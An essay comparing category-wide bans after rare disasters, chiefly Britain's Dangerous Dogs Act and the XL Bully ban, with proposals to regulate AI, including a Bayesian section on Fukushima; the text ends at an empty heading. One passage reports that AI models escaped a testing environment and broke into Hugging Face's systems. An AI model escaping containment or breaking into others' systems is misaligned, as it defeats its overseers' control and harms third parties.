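# Bans on whole categories after rare disasters, and what they teach about regulating AI

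## How one incident leads to a ban on a whole category

After a rare and shocking event, governments sometimes ban a whole class of things, such as a type of dog, a kind of gun, a toy, or a source of power. The ban covers every member of the class, including the many that have hurt nobody. People have argued over such laws for decades. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments have already switched off AI systems after incidents, and because a serious failure in July 2026 led to proposals ranging from audits to a permanent ban. The older bans are worth studying first because people have had time to count what happened afterwards.

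A category-wide ban forbids a whole class of things or activities, whether or not the particular item or owner has done harm. The event that puts such a ban on the political agenda is its triggering incident. Governments also have narrower tools. In a recall, a maker or regulator takes back a product because of a specific fault, and the maker can usually sell it again after fixing the fault. A licence lets people keep the thing if they meet conditions, such as a fee, a test or insurance. A suspension stops an activity for a time, usually during an investigation. A ban on a particular use allows ownership but forbids one way of using the thing, such as walking a large dog without a muzzle. The Canadian city of Edmonton controlled pit bulls with high licence fees, compulsory muzzles and fines instead of a ban (Hunter and Brisbin, *Panic Policy Making*, 2007).

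### The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is the standard example of a category-wide ban passed in a hurry. Dogs of many kinds attacked people in the first months of 1991. Hansard (1991), the official record of parliamentary debates, includes a list of cases that one MP read to the House of Commons on 23 May. A lurcher mauled a six-year-old girl in January. An Alsatian killed its owner, William Roach, in Manchester in February. A bull terrier attacked a baby in a pushchair in March. On 7 and 8 May, two Rottweilers, a collie and two pit bull terriers injured three more people. Then, on 18 May, a pit bull savaged six-year-old Rucksana Khan in Bradford.

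The Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, met the Kennel Club, the vets' associations and the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) the following Tuesday, and the government banned imports of fighting dogs from midnight. The next day he promised the Commons a ban on breeding and owning them. According to Hansard, he based his case on three recent attacks, all by pit bulls, which he called "of a different degree of seriousness altogether" from ordinary bites.

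Newspapers had been writing about pit bulls before the attack on Khan. *Dogs and the Criminology of Control* (Lawson 2019), a doctoral thesis by an RSPCA lobbyist who opposes the breed ban, gives the fullest account of the politics. It cites a *Daily Mirror* piece of 14 May that described the pit bull as "often a favourite of social inadequates". *Then They Came for the Dogs!* (Hallsworth 2011), an openly partisan essay by a criminologist, collects the labels of the time ("devil dogs", "weapon dogs") and the story that the animal's jaws lock. Baker quoted the animal psychologist Roger Mugford to MPs as saying that "all pit bulls go bad". Mugford later changed his mind and now testifies for owners. Newspaper polls showed strong support for a ban and clear support for registering all dogs, but the government refused to introduce registration.

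Baker presented the Bill on 4 June. On 10 June the Commons took all its stages in one sitting, under a timetable that ended line-by-line scrutiny at 3 am and the final debate at 4 am. The Bill became law on 25 July, 68 days after the attack on Khan, and possession of an unexempted dog became an offence on 30 November. In the timetable debate, also recorded in Hansard, the minister John MacGregor gave practical reasons for the hurry. He said that owners needed some months to choose between destroying a dog and applying to keep it, that breeders would exploit any gap, and that an import ban without a matching ban at home would breach Britain's international obligations. Nicholas Budgen, from MacGregor's own party, answered that slow procedure exists to protect the minorities whom a law affects, and said there was a strong suspicion that ministers were giving in to popular newspapers. MacGregor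 denied it. His reasons explain why a ban had to pass quickly once ministers had chosen it, but not why they chose it.

Section 1 of the UK's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* covers pit bull terriers and Japanese tosas, and lets the minister add other types bred for fighting. Allcock and Campbell's *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act* lists four types in total: those two, the Dogo Argentino and the Fila Brasileiro. Three of the four have hardly existed in Britain before or since, according to Claire Parkinson, who studies public perceptions of dangerous dogs. So in practice Parliament banned the pit bull, of which Britain had perhaps 10,000. Owners could keep a dog they already had if they neutered, marked, insured and registered it, and muzzled it in public. This exemption allowed existing dogs to live, but the type would die out with them. The Act also made it an offence to let a dog of any breed run dangerously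 out of control in a public place.

Lawson summarises two academic accounts that complicate the story of a government in a panic. In 2000, the regulation scholars Christopher Hood, Robert Baldwin and Henry Rothstein borrowed Jane Austen's phrase "a truth universally acknowledged" to describe the Act's reputation as a cardinal example of bad regulation. Lawson also cites a count of 35 editorials in the *Daily Telegraph* and *Sunday Telegraph* between 1991 and 1998 that held the Act up as the epitome of a bad law. An earlier study by Hood and colleagues had found that most of British dog control fitted the idea of a state doing the least it feasibly could. The breed ban was the exception, because it fitted the idea of a government following public opinion about a dreaded risk.

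In 2002, Martin Lodge and Hood described a "forced choice", in which a shock obliges a government to act but ministers pick a response that suits their existing plans. They argued that the attacks sped up changes to the criminal law that departments were already considering. That is consistent with the out-of-control offence, which the government had consulted on in June 1990, but it doesn't explain the ban on types well. Lawson also objects that Britain had a long history of similar attacks with no comparable reaction. Lodge and Hood saw no evidence that Britain had learned from other countries. Yet according to Hansard, Baker told MPs on 10 June that he had studied what other legislatures had done, and mentioned the Netherlands. It is unclear how much that study shaped the Bill.

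### From the attack to the statute

Psychologists and political scientists have each described part of the path from an incident to a law, which begins with how people judge risk. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, showed that people estimate how common something is "by the ease with which relevant instances come to mind", a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are usually easy to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable, such as a photograph of an injured child.

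People feeling strong emotion also tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect". Hearing the true figure may calm someone who overestimates the chance of a dog attack, but it will not calm someone who neglects probability, because their fear was never based on the figure. Baker's speech of 10 June is an example of probability neglect. He hoped that owners would look at pictures of what the dogs could do, think of their own and other people's children, and decide that the risk was too great, but he gave no estimate of that risk.

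Alarm then spreads from person to person, in a process that Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran called an availability cascade. People who know little about a danger take other people's worry as evidence of it, and people who doubt the danger keep quiet for fear of looking callous. Each new expression of alarm makes the incident easier to recall, which makes the danger more believable to the next person. Hunter and Brisbin add that reporters tend to reduce several causes (the owner, the training, the circumstances) to a single agent, which gives people one thing to fear. Several MPs voiced doubts about the 1991 Bill, yet it had an unopposed second reading, as Hansard for the House of Lords notes. This is consistent with a cascade, but MPs who really agreed with the Bill would also have left it unopposed, and the RSPCA had wanted certain breeds banned since at least 1989.

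The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. Officials therefore have no time to prepare a response before the public hears the news, and groups that already wanted to change the law have a proposal ready.

John Kingdon's theory accounts for the timing. Kingdon distinguished three things that usually develop separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists and campaigners keep in circulation, and the political situation. A law becomes possible when all three line up, and this "policy window" soon closes. British dog law is close to a test of this theory, because the problem and the proposal were both present two years before the government acted in 1991. In June 1989, after a series of Rottweiler attacks, MPs pressed the government to act on pit bulls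 too. The junior minister Douglas Hogg called a breed ban "manifest nonsense" and "a non-runner". In March 1990, according to the Labour front bench, the government voted down much the same provisions that it proposed in 1991. On 14 May 1991, four days before the attack on Khan, the Labour MP Terry Lewis tabled a motion, *Control Of Dangerous Breeds Of Dogs* (1991), that called for the destruction of all pit bulls and tosas.

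The politics had changed most. John Major had recently replaced Margaret Thatcher as prime minister, the country was in recession, and his party had lost a run of by-elections with a general election due. A major prison riot had damaged Baker's standing. The Labour MP John McAllion, who favoured a ban, told the Commons that the Bill showed how much weaker the government had become since 1989. As an opposition MP, he had a political motive for saying so, but the timing fits his explanation better than the claim that the dogs had changed.

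Hunter and Brisbin argue that breed bans come from panic, with little debate and no new information, but their own evidence is more mixed. Ten Canadian municipalities answered their survey, and officials in nine of them attributed the ban to public demand. One had banned several breeds as a precaution, with no attack or outcry. Two others had seen no attacks but acted out of fear about events nearby. Winnipeg, the first Canadian city with a ban, had recorded 28 serious biting incidents by pit bull types in 1989 alone. A single shocking event is a common route to a ban, but these cases show that it isn't the only one.

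### Why legislators under pressure choose a ban

Governments often choose a ban where a licence or a rule on use might do, partly because a ban takes less time to draft. When the opposition asked for compulsory insurance for owners of dangerous breeds, Baker said he had some sympathy, but that insurance was more complicated and might not be ready in time for the Bill. A general register needed staff, fees and enforcement, and he pointed out that Ireland's scheme had reached only a third of dogs. A ban needed little more than a name for the dogs it covered, though even that was difficult, because the pit bull is a cross-breed with no agreed definition. The drafters wrote "any dog of the type known as the pit bull terrier" and put the burden on the owner to prove that a dog was something else. This saved time in June but left the police and the courts to decide which dogs were of that type.

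A ban is also easy to explain. Baker could say in one sentence that he aimed to rid the country of these dogs, but a licensing scheme takes longer to describe. Hunter and Brisbin also note that officials expect voters to reward decisive action in a crisis and punish delay. Banning too much upsets some owners, but a minister who declines to act may lose office if a second child is mauled.

The number and reputation of owners can also affect which breeds a government bans. Baker put the intrinsic value of a pit bull at about £25 and expected to offer around £50 to an owner who had one destroyed. These owners were few, and the press had already portrayed them as thugs. Rottweilers had also caused serious injuries that spring, but Baker said he left them out because they had not been bred to fight. A local-authority official, however, told Lawson that the government's first list had included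 Rottweilers, and that ministers removed them because the breed's club had 100,000 members. This account is second-hand, though Lawson finds support for it in Baker's memoirs. Edmonton officials openly gave a similar reason in 2003, when they decided against restricting more breeds partly because the 8,000 owners would be outraged.

### The incidents that led to no ban

Shocking incidents do not generally lead to bans. Labour's home affairs spokesman, Roy Hattersley, put serious dog attacks at about ten a month over the two years before the Act, and nearly all of them led to no change in the law. In May 1990 MPs tabled a motion, *Control Of Fighting Dogs* (1990), after Rottweilers, a pit bull and an Alsatian had made life-threatening attacks within 24 hours of one another, but no ban followed that year. In the 1970s two notorious deaths involving German Shepherds did lead to legislation,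 but the Guard Dogs Act 1975 regulated how people kept guard dogs and did not restrict the breed.

The famous cases are therefore a biased sample in two ways. Writers look for examples among incidents that ended in a ban, which makes the step from incident to ban look more automatic than it is. They also remember notorious bans, so a law that 35 editorials cite as a standard example of folly often comes up in discussions of hasty regulation, while a ban that quietly worked may never be mentioned. A fair test has to include places that had similar incidents and did not impose a ban, as well as bans that nobody argues about any more.

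Defenders and opponents of such bans disagree on four questions, and evidence can help answer all of them. The first is what the incident shows about the category. Pit bulls made 111 of the 465 serious dog attacks in London in the year before the Act, and one MP cited the figure to argue that the ban would miss three quarters of the problem. But nobody had a reliable count of pit bulls, and if they were a tiny share of London's dogs, the same figure suggests they were far more dangerous than the rest. The second is whether the ban reduces harm, and not just the number of banned things. The third is where the harm goes, since users and suppliers may move to something else or somewhere else, which is known as displacement. Within three weeks of announcing the ban, Baker told MPs that many owners had taken their pit bulls to Ireland, which had then stopped pit bull imports. The fourth is persistence,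 or how long the ban stays in force, including after the reasons for it have weakened. Parliament has since amended the 1991 Act, and the pit bull is still a banned type.

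## Three views of what to do after a disaster

Almost everyone in this argument wants a government to respond to a disaster, but they disagree about what it should do in the following weeks, when the public is alarmed and ministers are in a hurry. Some would resist a ban and look for a narrower fault to fix. Others would pass the ban while they have the chance. A third group cares more about what officials had ready beforehand than about what ministers choose in those weeks.

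### Avoid the ban

The case against bans starts with how fear misleads people. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) attacked the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should guard against a possible harm even when they do not know whether it will happen or what would cause it. He objected that precautions carry their own risks. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its safety is beyond doubt protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. Telling that regulator to avoid risk does not help, because both choices are risky. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein concluded that applying the principle everywhere would mean "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all".

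People still feel that the principle tells them what to do because, Sunstein argues, they notice only some of the risks. The availability heuristic and probability neglect partly explain this. *Laws of Fear* adds three more habits of mind. Loss aversion makes a loss feel worse than a missed gain of the same size, so the people a new product hurts count for more than the people it would have helped. A belief that nature is benevolent makes human decisions look especially suspect. System neglect is the failure to see that a risk is part of a larger system, and that interfering with one part can create a new risk elsewhere. For example, a legislator who imagines streets without pit bulls may overlook the dogs their owners will buy instead.

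Sunstein holds that these errors follow a clear pattern, and that politicians and interest groups exploit them. If so, a legislature that acts straight after a vivid event will tend to be too strict about the hazard in the news and careless about the hazards its remedy creates. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, added that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures as well as the danger itself.

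Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that the public misjudges which risks are large and Congress responds with detailed orders to agencies. The agencies lack solid data, so they make cautious assumptions and write strict rules, which then seem to confirm that the danger was great. Breyer thought regulators in this position take up hazards in a more or less random order and pursue each one far beyond the point where the effort is worthwhile.

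Breyer's best-known example came from a lawsuit in his own court over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. Most of the site was already clean, and the parties were fighting over another $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. Burning it would have raised the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the dirt from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from politics, to compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives.

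A category-wide ban also raises a problem of fairness, because a ban on types of dog penalises the owner of a gentle dog for what other people's dogs did. If the rule were about behaviour, that owner could answer a complaint by showing that the dog is gentle, but a ban on types applies however the dog behaves.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) made a related argument, that alarm over an AI incident was leading lawmakers to the wrong tool. She was writing a week after two members of Congress proposed a bill that would require large AI companies to build what they called a kill switch, a means of shutting their systems down. The day before they proposed it, on 21 July 2026, the AI company OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had got out of a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

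OpenAI had lowered its models' safeguards to run the test, but its account of the incident emphasized how capable and persistent they were. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the technology historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise them. She argues that lawmakers who accept that the models were too powerful will look for a way to switch them off, but a kill switch would not address the failures she thinks the incident revealed. OpenAI had set up its containment badly and exposed another company to harm, and it had no outside oversight, no duty to disclose the tests beforehand and no clear liability.

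She then argues that a bad choice would be hard to undo, and gives the example of cookie notices on websites. Regulators and users know that these notices achieve little, but replacing an existing system takes far more political effort than designing a good one at the start. A blunt rule that Congress passes in a hurry could last for the same reason.

Klonick supports some forms of regulation: compulsory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal testing. She also concedes that safety researchers can plausibly claim to have been proved right, because they had warned of this kind of incident for years. A kill switch is not a ban, but her two main points, that alarm affects which tool lawmakers pick and that they will find it hard to change later, apply at least as strongly to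 bans.

### Ban the category

Supporters of bans think that some categories are dangerous as a whole, and that looking for a narrower fault wastes time while people get hurt. In 2023, Lawrence Newport led the campaign to ban the American Bully XL, a heavier relative of the pit bull, in England. He gave his reasons in the Skeptic magazine article *American Bully XL Attacks and the Campaign That Banned the Breed*.

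Newport argues that the Bully XL is dangerous because of how it was bred. People have bred dogs for particular behaviour for generations, and the behaviour persists in family pets. Pointers point, greyhounds chase small animals, and collies sometimes herd the family's children. Training removes only some of this. The men who ran dog fights bred from the winners, so Newport reasons that they were breeding for sustained violence. The Bully XL descends partly from those fighting lines, and later breeders inbred it for size. One of Newport's fellow campaigners found that at least half of the American Bullies on sale in Britain traced closely to a single dog, Killer Kimbo, whose four great-grandfathers were all the same dog. Newport rejects size as the explanation because some larger and stronger breeds kill people at a far lower rate.

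The RSPCA, which wanted some breeds banned in 1989, now leads a coalition of charities against breed bans. It argues that no breed is inherently more dangerous than another. Newport replies that the charities rely on counts of bites, in which a chihuahua's nip counts the same as a mauling that tears off an arm. He thinks the right measure is deaths, maulings and hospital admissions, because those are what people fear. By his count, American Bullies caused half of Britain's ten fatal dog attacks in 2022. The choice of measure matters well beyond dogs, because a category can cause few incidents and still account for most of the worst ones.

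Newport does blame some owners. Puppies cost as much as $4,000 when the breed was most popular, and some buyers wanted a dog that would intimidate people. But other buyers were families who believed sellers and clubs that called the dogs gentle. He says experienced and careful owners also suffered attacks. A licence that tests the owner would not help much if careful owners cannot prevent an attack.

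A bright line is also easier to enforce. A speed limit catches some safe drivers, but the police can enforce it with a camera. If the rule were only to drive safely, drivers could dispute every stop. Similarly, an officer who sees a Bully XL in the street without a muzzle can act at once. An officer who must judge whether a particular dog is dangerous needs expertise and evidence, and may have to wait until it hurts somebody. Supporters of bans accept that a bright line will catch harmless dogs, but they think preventing deaths justifies a smaller burden on many owners.

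Newport also acknowledges that the ban offers limited protection in the short term. Owners could keep the dogs they had, so people inside those homes remained at risk, and he reports two deaths there in 2024. He calls the breeding ban a "timer" on the threat because no new dogs will replace those already alive.

The argument from irreversible harm is stronger still, and the precautionary principle is most persuasive here. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies the principle to threats of serious or irreversible damage and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. The principle's defenders do not generally ask regulators to avoid every risk. A critical review of Sunstein's book in the magazine America defends the principle by arguing that people die while scientists work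 out the mechanism, and cites a figure of more than 60,000 deaths a year in the United States from industrial toxins.

Sunstein agrees with much of this. He accepts that it makes sense to spend heavily against a small chance of complete disaster, and that the precautionary principle can be read as a plea for "regulatory insurance". But he would replace the general principle with a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, together with close attention to costs and benefits. So he and the supporters of bans partly disagree about which hazards belong in that narrow class.

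Even a small yearly risk of irreversible harm adds up. Suppose that an activity has a chance *p* of causing an unrecoverable disaster each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* years safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, which may look tolerable in any single year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, so disaster is more likely than not. A society can absorb the loss from an ordinary accident, learn from it and change the rules, but it has to make rules against an unrecoverable disaster in advance because nobody can use the lesson afterwards.

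Governments also tend to prepare too little for extreme events. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observed that reviews after a disaster often find that policy had not allowed for them. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, a bipartisan commission found that the levee system's designers had planned for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones. Supporters of bans can therefore reply to Sunstein that people who overreact to a disaster had often taken the risk too lightly beforehand.

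Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar applied this reasoning to AI on 3 September 2026. They announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the heads of the main AI companies admit that they do not fully understand the technology. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all said that they would stop or delay development if it outpaced their safeguards, but Sanders and Casar say that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. The announcement also says that in four years models have gone from the first ChatGPT to systems that their makers cannot properly control, and that recent break-ins by AI systems, including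 the one at Hugging Face, show the loss of control starting. Sanders also argues on democratic grounds that a handful of company owners should not decide the future of humanity.

Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI, because they think good rules could make it safe. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which they think no rules could make safe. Violating the ban would carry a prison term of up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

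ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent AI from threatening human existence, takes a similar position. According to Klonick, its representative Andrea Miotti argued that the Hugging Face breach demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI. Miotti renewed a call for an international ban on developing such AI and compared frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to biological weapons. The states that joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention agreed never to develop these weapons, rather than to license them or audit their makers. By this comparison, a ban on superintelligent AI would have to be international because an AI system that nobody can control, like an engineered disease, could do damage far from the country that made it.

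Supporters of bans also have a practical reason to hurry. Bennear (2014), in *Economic Analysis and Policy Regret*, described a pattern in which the public puts little pressure on governments to reform before an extreme event and a great deal afterwards. Newport's experience fits this pattern. People told him at first that a ban was essentially impossible, and one political insider said he would have to make the dogs a national issue first. The prime minister announced the ban 77 days after the campaign began. If campaigners agree to wait for a careful review, the public may lose interest before it is finished, while the organisations that oppose a ban remain.

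### Prepare graduated powers beforehand

A government with nothing ready has to settle all of this within weeks. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argue that crises often produce some kind of governance but have not reliably produced good governance. They think that whether it works and lasts depends mostly on the institutions and technical preparation in place before the crisis.

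The paper argues that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present. The United States and China each want to win the AI race, and regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. A crisis could break the deadlock by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the people who can normally block them. According to the paper, how much good comes of it then depends on four things: how people frame the event, whether someone has the legitimate authority to act, whether channels for joint action already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align well enough for reforms to last.

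The paper bases most of its argument on three past crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries already had staff, expertise and emergency powers. All the major economies were suffering the same kind of damage, and officials understood how it spread. They acted quickly and then built lasting rules, including higher capital requirements for banks. The paper acknowledges that people still dispute how well the response worked. It also notes that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them, which it treats as a warning to any government that stays out of the preparations.

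The second case is WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain had recently created a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation let it coordinate the response, and the government afterwards centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally, because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan.

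COVID-19 is the paper's example of failure. The official death toll passed seven million, and countries had an obvious shared interest in cooperating. But the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments blamed one another, and many people distrusted experts. The pandemic led to few, if any, lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats.

Preparation in this sense goes beyond drafting a ban to planning a graduated response, which is a set of measures of rising severity, each tied in advance to a level of risk or evidence. Under banking rules since 2008, for example, regulators score the largest banks, and a bank that crosses a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning requirements and a demand for extra capital. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues want draft treaties, agreed limits, safety institutes with a formal role in a crisis,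 and emergency powers with defined triggers and democratic accountability. Such measures give officials options between doing nothing and banning the whole category.

The XL Bully ban shows why the contents of the set matter. A minister could ban a type of dog by adding it to the 1991 Act, which took little more than a signature, as Newport explains. In 2023 a ban was therefore one of the quickest things a minister could do.

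Historians and policy scholars at Duke University reached compatible conclusions by studying oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan for the book *Policy Shock*. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), argues that crises do not always lead to regulation. Mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have done so. Major regulation can also arrive without a crisis, as America's Acid Rain Program did in 1990. Because the researchers deliberately chose cases where some change had followed, the book is better evidence of how governments respond than of how often they respond.

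*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an earlier presentation from the same project, lists what separates significant change from cosmetic change. One factor is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. Others are the severity of the harm, whether people think the same thing could happen to them, and how persuasive the story of the crisis is. A series of crises can also make significant change more likely, because officials refine their ideas between one and the next. Balleisen notes that the process often takes a decade or more, since finding the causes and designing a policy are both difficult.

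He suggests that governments consider a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. He also wants policymakers to look at the full range of measures, weigh the new risks each would create, and plan to review whatever they adopt. Much of this is similar to Sunstein's view.

Such a body can still fail. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, compared the NTSB with the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents and has a much poorer record. She concluded that independence is necessary but not sufficient, and that leadership and good relations with industry and regulators also matter. She quotes a 2014 congressional hearing in which the board's chairman was blamed for driving away all its experienced investigators.

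*Managing the Next Financial Crisis*, from the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers and economists, urges governments to strengthen their emergency powers in normal times, before memories of the last crisis fade. An article from Columbia Business School also argues for preparing early. It says the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would have had an easier task in the 2008 financial meltdown if the country had decided beforehand how to organise an emergency response.

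### The dispute over waiting for a warning

People who work on AI safety often talk about a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that convinces the public and governments to prevent a larger one. Some hope for one, or at least plan around one. Others, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, think this is unwise because an incident may bring no useful response.

The first difficulty is recognising the warning. If an AI system caused deaths in several hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and the public might have moved on before investigators found the common cause. An AI system could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen without the pathogen showing any sign of AI involvement. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, even without having to consider whether AI was involved.

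People can agree on what happened in a near miss and still disagree about whether disaster was close, the safeguards held, or the fault was just a minor bug. Once the developer fixes the bug and nothing worse follows for a while, people get used to incidents of that kind. Even when AI has plainly caused real harm, governments may respond by buying more of it, such as AI for cyber defence after a large AI-driven cyberattack. If the most dangerous systems arrive soon after the first clear warning, even a well-targeted response could come too late.

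These writers conclude that campaigners should explain the danger and build support for restrictions now. An incident will persuade mainly people who already understand what it means, so this work is necessary whether or not one happens.

Others in the same circles see more value in incidents. Some compare AI with aviation, where investigators learn from each crash, and doubt that researchers can make AI safe without studying real failures. Others would stop talking in terms of warnings and prepare for any time policymakers are unusually willing to listen, whatever the reason.

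Wilkinson and colleagues are closer to the sceptics than their subtitle, *How a crisis could lead to global coordination*, might suggest. They do not call crises desirable, and they use COVID-19 to show that even an enormous one can achieve little. They disagree with campaigners for an immediate ban about whether governments could agree on binding limits before a crisis. If the sceptics are right, graduated powers also need triggers other than a public disaster, such as a model's test results. A plan that depends on an unmistakable catastrophe might never be used, or be used too late.

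### Where the three views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many owners of harmless dogs should bear a burden to save one life. But much of it depends on facts, starting with whether the banned category is more dangerous than others. Newport thinks the Bully XL is far more dangerous than other dogs. Sunstein's work gives a reason to distrust any such judgment formed soon after a vivid attack.

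The two sides also disagree about whether a ban reduces harm or only displaces it. The answer could depend on whether a study counts all bites or only deaths, so each side's preferred measure needs checking.

Supporters of bans say that a government that waits will probably do nothing, while Klonick says that one that hurries will be stuck with the result. Both could be right, because a law could be nearly impossible to pass before a disaster or repeal after one. The content of the first draft would then matter enormously. Past bans provide evidence on this, through how long they lasted and whether governments fixed the bad ones.

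People who want to prepare powers in advance claim that governments with institutions and graded measures already in place respond better than governments without them. The financial crisis and COVID-19 fit that claim, but the two crises also differed in many other ways. A comparison of how governments with different powers responded to similar incidents would be more convincing.

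## What one disaster shows about the danger of a category

How much people can learn from a disaster about the danger of its category depends on what they already knew. The first crash of a new kind of aircraft gives passengers good reason to doubt the design, but one more car crash adds almost nothing to what they know about cars. A standard formula quantifies this difference.

### Updating an accident rate

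Suppose that accidents happen independently and at some steady average rate, so that the number in any period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Nobody knows the rate exactly, so an analyst starts with a spread of plausible rates, usually a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The first, *a*, works like a count of past accidents. The second, *b*, works like the number of years over which they happened. The estimated rate is *a*/*b* accidents a year. If one accident then happens in *T* years of operation, the analyst adds one to the accidents and *T* to the years, and the new estimate is

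(*a* + 1) / (*b* + *T*).

One accident can justify a large change in the estimated risk of a new technology but almost none for a familiar one. Suppose two technologies both start with an estimated 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century, and each has one accident in the next ten years. The first is new and the analyst has little evidence about it, so *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 50. Its estimate becomes 1.5/60, or 0.025, which is 2.5 times the original. The second is familiar, with *a* at 50 and *b* at 5,000. Its estimate becomes 51/5,010, or about 0.0102, a rise of under 2%.

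Even for a familiar technology, one accident can raise the estimate by a large proportion. Compared with ten years and no accident, one accident multiplies the estimate by 1 + 1/*a*. The proportional change therefore depends on how many accidents are already on the record, not on how many years. A technology with a long, clean record might have *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 5,000. Its first accident would roughly triple the estimate, from 0.0001 to 0.0003 a year. A newspaper could truthfully report that the risk had tripled, though the technology would still be far safer than either of the two above.

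Dogs are a familiar hazard. Britain had about ten serious dog attacks a month in the two years before the Dangerous Dogs Act, or some 240 in total. One more, however horrifying, should have raised an estimate of the rate by about 0.4%. The case for the Act had to rest on the other 240, many of which happened while ministers were still rejecting a ban.

### What Fukushima did to the estimates

In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) applied this formula and three other models to the March 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Japan. Major disasters are too few to analyse alone, so they included every core meltdown, partial or complete, whether or not radiation escaped. They listed nine between 1959 and 1989 and counted the three meltdowns at Fukushima as a single tenth accident. By then, the world's reactors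 had operated for a total of about 14,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year).

| Model | Meltdowns per million reactor-years before Fukushima | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, past accidents only | 618 | 667 | up 8% |
| Constant rate, with a Gamma prior | 407 | 439 | up 8% |
| Rate that falls steadily over time | 10 | 32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 44 | 1,950 | 44 times |

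The Gamma prior came from an American engineering study and amounted to one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. It had little effect on the size of the revision, because nine accidents were already on record and a tenth could not change the estimate much.

Both constant-rate models treat a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to a modern one. The third model allows for safety improving over time, which makes its estimate before Fukushima much lower and the accident more surprising. The fourth, a Poisson Exponentially Weighted Moving Average, discounts old evidence by about 19% a year on these data. Evidence from ten years earlier counts for about an eighth of its original weight, and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster for less than 1%. Because hardly any accidents still carry much weight, the formula treats a 50-year-old industry like a new one.

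The 44-fold figure is fragile. It appears in the paper's results table, but the abstract gives a factor of ten. The journal version, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014), compared three definitions of an accident and found that the simpler models fail once the count includes less serious events as well as major disasters. So which model looks right depends partly on which events are counted.

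No power reactor melted down in the decade after Fukushima, which fits the model with a steadily falling rate best. For the 433 reactors operating at the time of the accident, that model implies about one meltdown in 70 years, and the constant-rate model about three a decade. The weighted model implies about 0.85 a year immediately after Fukushima, though its estimate would have dropped with each quiet year. A tripling seems more believable than an 8% or 44-fold increase, but one decade without a meltdown is too little evidence to be sure.

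The accident also revealed failures that a count of meltdowns leaves out. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that evidence of waves over ten metres high in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that the operator and a regulator under the industry's influence ignored it. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, add that engineers' safety assessments assume perfect compliance with the rules, which Fukushima showed to be false. These failures are a reason to raise our estimate of the risk a lot for plants in hazardous places under weak regulators, and less for other plants. A single rate for all reactors would hide that difference.

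### How many dogs a ban has to remove

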